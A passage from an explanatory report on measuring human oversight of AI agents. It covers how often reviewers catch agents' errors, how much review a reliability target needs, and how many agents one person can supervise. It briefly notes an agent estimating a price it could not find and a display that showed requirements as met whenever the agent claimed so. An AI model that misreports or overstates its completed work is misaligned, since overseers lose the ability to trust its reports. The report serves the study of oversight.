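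Yan's study suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Another group of 35 participants set rules in advance for which actions to allow, refuse or ask about, and so saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were prompted about, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt. Some of this gap could be a selection effect, because participants who had set a rule to refuse an action never saw a prompt for it. But even counting these automatic refusals, the group blocked only 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% among people who saw every prompt. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The sessions required only about two minutes of decisions, too little to cause much fatigue, so the study doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions.

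Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, chose the commands, and published the comparison to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, found the result for human reviewers easy to believe. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour, but he noted that the automated check still missed 11%.

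The experiment is strong evidence that people in this setting approve most dangerous commands, but another company can't infer its own detection rate from it. Other companies can repeat the experiment, though small ones would struggle to test the fatigue result. To have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 17% to 5%, a team would need about 105 seeded commands early in sessions and another 105 late in sessions. At two a day, the illustrative team would take five months.

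### Three ways to measure oversight of finished code

A permission prompt takes seconds to judge, but a delivery may take a quarter of an hour, and even a reviewer who works hard on it can miss the defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things a company might measure. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did, such as running the code or rereading the requirements. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

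In one task, the agent had written code to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund revealed it, because the total should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases.

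| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28. They did extra checks in 92% of cases, but only 39% of cases ended with working code, so a company that logged only whether reviewers did extra checks would overestimate how well they catch and fix errors. The most common failure was doing extra checks but none that were relevant to the defect. In five cases, participants had the evidence on the screen but did not understand what it meant.

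Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught a defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. They helped to compare one person's tasks, but not to compare people, because some rate themselves generously on everything. Keyboard activity was misleading, because participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. Someone who isn't typing may be reading.

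The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The fix rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. The increase could be due to feedback, practice or both.

Seeing an obvious failure seemed to help participants only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is just a hint. If it holds up, revealing each seeded error immediately will mainly improve the next review.

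The participants wrote short Python functions that nobody would ever use, and one said the low stakes made them check less. But the agent's initial code was wrong in four of the six tasks, far more often than most developers would tolerate, which should have made people suspicious. The 39% figure could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary work.

### Faster review without better detection

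If reviewers miss errors because they do the wrong checks, a clearer account of the agent's work might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft that tested this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to answer questions and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

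The first study looked at how people used this record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The ranking is tentative because each summary came with different questions, but it suggests that a description of sensible steps can hide a mistake in one of them.

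For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The paper reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

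| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken, when participants correctly identified a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 |
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence out of 7, when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster, which would look like a success in any measure of burden. But their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this confidence, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed to have met it.

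Accuracy was higher with the new display by two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They also rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. The gain therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms, and the detection rate stayed at 54%.

All these results are uncertain because there were so few judgements. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for the effect on confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. The display could also have raised or lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points without a study of this size revealing it.

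## Working out how much review a reliability target requires

Once a team knows roughly what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can work out how much of the agent's output they need to check. Benchmarks usually report how often an agent succeeds alone. But a hospital that plans to have staff check some of the output needs to know how much they must check for the agent and reviewers together to meet its standard.

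### The READY method

READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is a procedure for working out how much review a reliability target requires. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues developed it at the data company Scale AI and tried it on clinical audits (*READY or Not*, 2026). In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage.

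1. **Define success.** Here, the agent succeeds if its verdict matches the reference verdict.
2. **Run the agent on representative cases.** The researchers ran each system on 750 cases and saved its verdicts and confidence.
3. **Choose the cheapest review policy that meets the target.** A *review policy* is a rule for deciding which work goes to a person. In this study, a person reviews every case in which the agent's confidence is below a threshold. The agent has already finished by then, so the researchers can try every threshold on the saved runs. They use only half of the cases, 375, for this step.
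4. **Freeze the policy.** Nobody may change the threshold after this point.
5. **Test it on the other 375 cases.** The policy qualifies only if the data support the target with 95% confidence. If it fails, the team needs new cases before it can test another threshold.

In symbols, step 3 is

minimize *C*(*π*) subject to *R*(*π*) ≥ *Y*

Here *π* is the review policy, *C* its average cost per case, *R* the share of cases that end correctly under it, and *Y* the target. In words, among the policies that are reliable enough, choose the cheapest. With a confidence threshold, the two quantities are

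*R* = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *h*

*C* = *cost of running the agent* + *e* × *cost of one review*

where *e* is the review rate, *a* is the agent's accuracy on the cases that nobody reviews, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. The agent runs on every case anyway, so the cheapest policy is the one with the lowest review rate. The agent's overall accuracy does not appear in either formula. An agent that is often wrong but doubtful when it is wrong can have a high *a*, because its errors go to a person.

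### Two systems with the same accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems against a target of 76%. The two they highlight, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, had almost the same accuracy on the first half of the cases. The last row of the table assumes 10 minutes per review because the researchers did not measure review time.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
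| Review rate needed to qualify at 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on unreviewed cases, second half | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review, second half | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower 95% confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Review hours per 1,000 cases | 65.3 | 49.3 |

Choosing Sonnet 5 would save 16 hours of review per 1,000 cases, a saving that a ranking by accuracy would not show. The gap is larger at an 80% target, where the review rates are 59.2% and 41.6%.

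The two systems were less evenly matched than the first row suggests. The paper's breakdown by verdict implies that on the second half, GPT-5.4 alone was right in 260 of 375 cases (69.3%) and Sonnet 5 in 282 (75.2%). Over all 750 cases, Sonnet 5 was about three points more accurate. This difference explains part of Sonnet 5's higher reliability in the test, but not its lower review rate, because the researchers set the thresholds on the first half, where the two were level.

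### Why so much review seems to buy so little

Getting from 72.8% to 76% requires so much review (39% of cases) mainly because the policy must meet the 76% minimum with statistical confidence. In practice, GPT-5.4 with review reached 82.8% on the second half, 13 points more than it reached there alone.

A threshold can look good on the first 375 cases by luck, so the researchers choose one that reaches 81% on those cases, five points above the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. A system called GLM-5.2 did not qualify because its margin was too small. With a review rate of 10.9%, its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was only 72.5%.

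The formula for *R* gives a rough idea of how much the margin matters. The table shows the review rate an agent with 72.8% accuracy would need if, as the study assumes, 90% of reviewed cases ended correctly.

| How the team picks cases for review | To reach 76% | To reach 81% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 19% | 48% |
| Only cases the agent got wrong | 4% | 9% |

The margin more than doubles the review needed in both rows. Some of that review turned out to be unnecessary. A looser threshold that sent only 12.0% of Sonnet 5's cases to review had a lower bound of 78.3% on the second half, which is also above 76%. But nobody could have known that before the test, and GPT-5.4 failed with a similar review rate. A larger sample of cases would reduce the uncertainty and allow a smaller margin.

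The table also shows how strongly the amount of review needed depends on picking the right cases. At 39.2% and 29.6%, the two systems did better than random selection but far worse than perfect selection. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.601 for GPT-5.4 and 0.681 for Sonnet 5, where chance would give 0.5. The paper's figures imply that 61 of the 111 Sonnet 5 cases sent to review were already right, and that 43 of Sonnet 5's 93 errors went through unreviewed.

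Confidence values must also vary enough to provide useful thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five different values, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target. Gaps between confidence values also make comparisons at a single target unreliable. Two other systems had identical accuracy, but the one whose confidence better predicted its errors needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for the other, because its next available threshold overshot the target. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is more convincing because it also holds at 80%.

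An untested policy may require less review than the best one tried so far. Chatrath and colleagues tested a second rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to review, along with any yes or no below a confidence threshold. They expected it to waste effort, but it cut the review rate to 31.2% for GPT-5.4 and 21.1% for Sonnet 5, and both models still qualified. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. A team should therefore try simple rules based on its own error records before relying on the agent's confidence.

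The review rate also depends on how success is defined. When the researchers additionally required an audit free of serious procedural faults, the rates rose to 46.9% and 41.6%, and the gap between the two systems nearly halved. Newer models have since outperformed both, so the percentages are useful mainly to illustrate the method.

### When reviewers miss errors

The study assumes a 90% success rate for reviewed cases, and no clinician reviewed any of them. This rate differs from the detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, because more than half of the reviewed cases needed no correction. If reviewers fix every error they catch and never change a right answer to a wrong one, a 90% success rate corresponds to a detection rate of about 78%.

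If reviewers catch only 55% of errors, roughly the share people caught in Microsoft's study of browser agents, about 80% of reviewed cases would end correctly. Chatrath and colleagues repeated their whole procedure with that figure.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate if 90% of reviewed cases end correctly | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Review rate if 80% do | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| Review hours per 1,000 cases at 90% | 65.3 | 49.3 |
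| Review hours per 1,000 cases at 80% | 114.7 | 69.3 |

Weaker reviewers add 49 hours for GPT-5.4 but only 20 for Sonnet 5. The increase is probably somewhat overstated, because a higher review rate adds cases where the agent was more confident and more often right. More than 80% of reviewed cases should therefore end correctly.

More review can make up for poor reviewers only up to a point. If 80% of reviewed cases end correctly, reviewing everything gives a reliability of 80%, and a target of 85% is out of reach unless the agent gets more than 85% of unreviewed cases right. None of the systems did that well. A team in that situation has to improve the reviewing or the agent.

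### Policies that show reviewers where to look

A confidence threshold determines which cases reviewers open, but they still have to find the error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a policy that also points reviewers to the suspected error. SNAP is the US program that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to cover part of the benefits themselves.

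The simulation compares a statistical model that ranks cases by risk with an AI tool that flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. With risk scores alone, a reviewer spends 10 minutes searching each part of a case and has a 50% chance of finding the errors in it. With the AI tool, a reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag, 80% of flags are real, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real ones. In an hour, a reviewer could check 12 flags and would correct about 7.7 errors on average. A reviewer with only risk scores could search six parts in an hour and would find the errors in three of them on average if every part contained errors, but most parts contain none.

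Using risk scores alone requires about seven times as much review as a combined policy, in which reviewers check flags in order of risk and then search the riskiest of the remaining cases. Both policies miss some errors, and flags cannot reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned. The flagging tool is hypothetical, so the sevenfold saving depends on assumptions about its accuracy, although Chohlas-Wood found that the combined policy had a clear advantage across a wide range of those assumptions.

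Flags from a separate checker might help with agents too, because an agent cannot report doubt about an error it hasn't noticed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but an agent or a tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs. These figures are approximate because an AI model did the labelling.

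A team can also review single steps while the agent is working. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives the expected cost per case as

*c*ₐ × *decisions* + (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ) × *decisions sent to a person*

where *c*ₐ is the cost of a decision the agent makes alone, *c*ₕ is the cost of one sent to a person, and both counts are averages. If a run has 20 decisions, 2 of them go to a person, and each takes that person 3 minutes, the case costs 6 minutes of human time. Testing such a policy is harder than testing a threshold at the end, because each answer changes what the agent does next. Saved runs are no longer enough, and the team has to run or simulate the agent again under every policy it wants to compare. READY allows for policies of this kind, but its authors have not yet tested one.

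### The break-even test

A policy can meet its reliability target and still take more time than it saves. The simplest check is

*break-even ratio* = *supervision time* ÷ *time to do the task by hand*

This ratio is a special case of the burden ratio that Wu and colleagues define in *Avatar Intelligence*, with every weight except the one on supervision time set to zero. When it is above 1, supervising the agent takes longer than doing the task by hand.

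The illustrative team spends 46 minutes supervising each task, including recovery from interruptions. If the same task takes 60 minutes by hand, the ratio is 46 ÷ 60 = 0.77. The agents save 14 minutes per task, or 9.3 hours a day across 40 tasks. Any one of the following changes would eliminate that saving.

| What changes | Now | Ratio reaches 1 at |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per review | 15 | 29 |
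| Requests per task | 3 | 5.8 |
| Corrections per task | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Tasks that someone has to redo by hand | 0% | 23% |
| Minutes to do the task by hand | 60 | 46 |

The last row matters because briefing and review take time even when the task is small. Suppose half of the team's tasks take 30 minutes by hand and 40 to supervise, while the other half take 90 by hand and 52 to supervise. The averages are still 60 and 46, but the ratio is 1.33 for the short tasks and 0.58 for the long ones. If the team did the short tasks by hand, its average would fall from 46 minutes to 41. It should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each kind of task.

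Work that the team has to throw away can also push the ratio above 1. Suppose a person reviews each result and redoes the task from scratch if the result is unusable. Delegating then saves time only if

*share of usable results* > *review time* ÷ *time by hand*

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, provides figures for this calculation. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes, so at least 27% of results would have to be usable for delegation to break even. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If only those results were usable and an expert redid the rest, the ratio of time spent with the model to time spent without it would be (109 + 0.61 × 404) ÷ 404 = 0.88. The true ratio was probably lower, since a result can be usable without being better than an expert's, and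 many faults can be fixed without redoing the whole task. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. But even if every result were usable, the ratio would be 0.27 unless review became faster.

METR's 2025 trial found a ratio above 1. The result is usually summarized as tasks taking 19% longer with AI, which is an average of proportional changes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed the data and found that total hours rose by 24%, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 53%. A manager who wants to know how many hours a tool saves needs the change in total hours, based on measured times. To measure how long tasks take by hand, the team could choose a few at random each week and do them without an agent.

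### Fixing reliability before comparing time

The ratio has a serious weakness, which is that careless review improves it. In the model of Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker who delegates a task checks the result and redoes it if they detect an error. With an agent whose own running cost is negligible, this gives

*success rate* = *p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *p*ₕ

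*time* = *checking time* + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *time by hand*

where *p*ₐ is the agent's success rate, *p*ₕ is the person's success rate by hand, and *φ* is the detection rate. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the person 95%, checking takes 15 minutes, and the task takes 60 minutes by hand.

| Detection rate | Success rate | Minutes per task | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.5% | 33 | 0.55 |
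| 50% | 84.3% | 24 | 0.40 |

The reviewer who misses half the errors has the better ratio only because they redo less work. Their results are worse than if they had never used the agent. A team should therefore set a reliability target and find a policy that meets it before calculating the ratio.

Lijo gives the example of an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would do it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without it, a ratio of 0.69. But only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it.

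When an agent saves time but lets more defects through, the team can calculate how many minutes each extra defect would have to take up to cancel the saving. Lijo calls this the *break-even defect cost*. It equals the minutes saved per task divided by the extra defects per task. For the consultants it is about 47 minutes, so GPT-4 was worth using only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than that. If the illustrative team's 14-minute saving came with two extra defects per 100 tasks, the agents would be worth using only if each defect took up less than 14 ÷ 0.02 = 700 minutes.

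The same reasoning shows when a team can stop reviewing. In Lijo's model, checking is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above

*average time to find an error* ÷ (*cost of a missed error* − *cost of repairing it in review*)

If checking a result for errors takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10, and missing one wastes 600, review saves time when the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the team would need to check 352 results of the same kind and find no errors. The team in the example corrects 12 of its 40 deliveries each day, or 30%, so it has to keep reviewing.

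## Estimating how many agents one person can supervise

The illustrative team's 46 minutes of supervision per task limit how many tasks it can finish in a day. The number of agents one person can run at once also depends on when the agents need help. Robotics researchers began studying this question in the early 2000s, and most estimates still start from their formula for fan-out.

### The basic formula

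Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. The robot works acceptably for its neglect time, *NT*, and then needs attention for its interaction time, *IT*. It therefore takes up *IT* ÷ (*NT* + *IT*) of the person's time, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

*fan-out* = (*NT* + *IT*) ÷ *IT* = *NT* ÷ *IT* + 1

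Suppose an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. It takes up 3 minutes in every 18, or one sixth of the person's time, so one person can supervise six such agents (a fan-out of 6). At any moment, five agents are working and the person is dealing with the sixth. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a person can also use the time a robot leaves free to do other work.

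The estimate depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich picture a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls the longer the robot goes without attention. Neglect time ends when the curve drops below a threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose a coding agent follows the agreed design for 10 minutes, then drifts from it but keeps producing code that passes the tests until minute 25. With 3-minute interactions, the fan-out is 4.3 for a team that cares about the design and 9.3 for a team that cares only about the tests.

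### Robots in a maze

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula on simulated robots. Eight people raced to find ten targets in a series of mazes, and each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress. A second competition used mazes with fewer obstacles.

| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
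|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and tries to get closer | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | Plans a way round whatever it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The controls were the same throughout, so the range from 1.5 to 9 comes mainly from the robots' abilities and the difficulty of the maze. An estimate of how many agents one person can supervise means little without a description of both.

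Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, so they calculated it by dividing the time robots stayed active by the fan-out. Interaction time should be the same for every robot when the controls are identical, and in the first competition it varied only from 2.8 to 3.1. When the screen was too small to show the whole maze, interaction time rose by 25% to 46%, and the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

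Another test varied the robots' speed. A slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so a person can neglect it for longer. People kept an average of 4.44 slow "bounce" robots moving, but only 1.62 of the same robots at five times the speed. The fast robots still covered almost twice as much ground in total (1.62 × 5 = 8.1, compared with 4.44). A faster AI model can likewise reduce the number of agents a person can run while increasing the work that gets done, so the number of agents running is a poor measure of productivity.

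The calculated interaction time also fell in this test, from 3.5 with the slowest robots to 2.5 with the fastest. Olsen and Wood argue that this happened because a person with fewer robots spends less time checking on them and switching between them. If so, a team that measures interaction time with only one agent running will underestimate how long interactions take with several.

### Getting the two times from logs

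Neglect time is the easier of the two to estimate. The team measures the time from the person's last message until the agent makes a request, delivers or stalls, or the person intervenes, then averages this over all stretches of work. Olsen and Wood adopted a similar measure after their first method failed. They had placed unsupervised robots at random in a maze and timed how long each made progress. These times were consistently longer than the neglect times in real use, because people redirected robots heading for a dead end and gave shorter errands to robots they didn't trust.

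*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) builds this gap into the formula by separating the time a robot can work unaided from the time its operator believes it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated fan-out. The robot's ability set the maximum, and actual fan-out fell further below that maximum as the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate grew. A company that installs a better agent may therefore see no change in fan-out until its staff learn to leave the agent unattended for longer.

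Logs can also overstate neglect time. If an agent misreads its instructions after 10 minutes and keeps working for another 20, the log shows 30 minutes of activity, but only the first 10 were acceptable. Someone has to read a sample of corrected work to find where each agent went wrong.

Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, deciding what to do next and giving the command. An agent's log records only the command. A team can capture the rest with screen recordings or diaries, or estimate interaction time with Olsen and Wood's indirect method. The team gives a person more agents than they can handle, checks at regular intervals how many are working, and divides the average length of a stretch of work by the average number of agents working. If agents work for 15 minutes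 at a time and four are working on average, each stretch requires 3.75 minutes of attention. The estimate is valid only if the person does nothing else during the test.

Many current agents don't work alone for long enough to give a high fan-out. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's study lasted 45 seconds. If an agent works for that long and then needs 45 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 2.

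### Adding the time agents wait

With six agents, the basic formula works only if each one needs help at the exact moment the person finishes with another. Real requests bunch together. People also take time to notice that an agent has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added a waiting time, *WT*:

*fan-out* = *NT* ÷ (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

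If each cycle has 15 minutes of neglect time, 3 of interaction and 2 of waiting, the estimate is 15 ÷ (3 + 2) + 1 = 4 agents, compared with 15 ÷ 3 + 1 = 6 if waiting is left out.

*WT* includes the time an agent waits while the person helps another, and the time before the person notices a problem. *IT* includes the time the person spends thinking about the problem and the time they spend working out again what the agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure the latter separately, but it can take a long time. If the 3 minutes in the example covered only the decision, and the person needed another 3 to get back into each agent's task, the fan-out would be 3.5 even with no waiting.

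The formula counts a minute of an agent's waiting the same as a minute of the person's attention, even though a waiting agent takes up none of the person's time. In the example, a person supervising four agents would be busy for 12 minutes in every 20. The formula therefore leaves the person some spare time, but Cummings and Mitchell still present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction. Waiting time also depends on how many agents are running, so a team can't measure it with two agents and use that figure to decide whether to run eight.

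Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones that had to strike targets on schedule. Unexpected events forced them to change the plan 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another.

| Source of delay | Average length |
|---|---|
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 seconds |
| The operator was working out and sending a solution | 82 seconds |
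| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 seconds |

Including the delays reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning display. The reduction was smallest with the most automated display, on which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, and in the busier session their drones waited longer than the drones of people using the most automated display. Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough.

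AI agents usually signal when they need something, so noticing should take less time than it did with the drones. But the developers Long and colleagues interviewed still missed some requests, and an agent that doesn't realize it has gone wrong won't ask for help.

### Why delays grow so quickly

A simple queue model shows the effect of bunching. Suppose one person serves several agents in the order they ask. Each agent works for an average of 15 minutes, then needs an average of 3 minutes of the person's time. Both times vary at random, and the calculation assumes they follow exponential distributions, in which short times are common and long ones rare. An agent does nothing while it waits.

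| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before attention | Agents working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.5 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.9 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 3.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 4.3 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 7.8 minutes | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 12.6 minutes | 4.9 |

With four agents, the average wait is close to the 2 minutes assumed earlier, so the estimate of four is at least self-consistent. With six, an agent waits longer than the 3 minutes of attention it then receives. Increasing the number from six to ten almost triples the wait and adds less than one working agent. No more than five agents can be working on average, however many the person starts, because each 15-minute stretch of work requires 3 minutes of the person's attention.

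The waits in the table would be worse if waiting agents could keep sending new requests. When requests come from a very large group, so that a few stalled agents hardly affect the flow, the average wait is

*interaction time* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is *utilisation*, the share of time the person is busy. With 3-minute interactions, the wait is 3 minutes at 50% utilisation, 7 at 70%, 27 at 90% and 57 at 95%.

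Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, an operator reaches that level between four and five agents. The 70% limit is a rule of thumb, since delays rise smoothly through that point. It also comes from research on supervising vehicles, where a late response can mean losing an aircraft. Operators with too little work get bored and also lose track of what is happening.

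The illustrative team spends 30.7 of its 32 hours on supervision, a utilisation of 96%. To stay at 70%, it would have to cut its 40 tasks a day to 29. The 70% limit may be stricter than necessary, because a finished delivery can wait an hour for review without much harm. A request that stops an agent from working is more urgent, so the team could run above 70% if someone always answered requests before starting another review. But people would lose more time switching between tasks. Agents that search for missing facts before asking would help by lengthening their neglect time.

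### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

Cummings and Mitchell found earlier simulations in which one operator controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. Robotaxi companies now have many more vehicles per person. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 vehicles. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride had, on average, at most about 1.8 minutes of a remote worker's time, including time spent waiting.

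Other companies disclosed less. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarizes the answers of seven US companies to questions the senator sent in February 2026. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out neglect or interaction times from the staffing ratio. Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per staff member is consistent with very different request rates. Assuming each request took 30 seconds, each vehicle would request help about twice an hour if staff were busy 70% of the time, but only about once every three and a half hours if they were busy 10% of the time.

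Rules can also set the ratio. Human Progress, a website, reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the requirement.

Several features of the work let one person cover so many cars, and few of them apply to supervising office agents. Waymo's letter to the senator describes exchanges that typically last seconds. Staff might check whether a passenger has left something behind or provide a path around an obstacle. They take the next request from any car instead of watching particular vehicles, and this pooling evens out bunches of requests. An office agent's question about a half-finished database migration usually has to go to the person who knows the project, who may need several minutes to recall it.

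Driverless vehicles can also manage without a person's answer to a request for help. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before a person replies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. An office agent can often stop safely too, but its task then stops. If the agent guesses instead, it may do hours of work that depends on the guess.

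The largest difference is that someone has to review an office agent's work, such as a contract or a code change, before it is used, while a passenger's completed journey needs no such check. If one person's 43 office agents each delivered one piece of work a day, reviewing it all at the illustrative team's 15 minutes apiece would take almost 11 hours.

Office agents may also be harder to understand than vehicles. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that opaque agents which adapt over time and delegate to other agents weaken the supervisor's understanding of the system and add to the workload. The paper does not measure this effect, but it would lengthen each interaction.

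Even for cars, a staffing ratio doesn't measure the quality of the remote workers' answers. According to the senator's report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the vehicle incorrect information.

### People running several coding agents

The best direct evidence on AI agents comes from an experiment by Long and colleagues, published in September 2026, that tested a dashboard called ParallelPilot. Sixteen developers each worked on two small apps, one with the dashboard and one with only GitHub Copilot, a coding agent. Half used the dashboard first. The developers had 20 minutes for each app and six tickets (small, well-described jobs) to complete. The dashboard analyzed the tickets beforehand and suggested which ones could run at the same time.

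| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |

Throughput rose by 63%. The improvement may be larger, since 14 of the 16 developers finished every ticket with the dashboard and had no chance to do more. The experiment can't separate the effects of better planning and better monitoring, but the ratings suggest that monitoring mattered. Developers' agreement that they noticed when agents finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 on a seven-point scale. Failure to notice was also the main source of delay for the drone operators.

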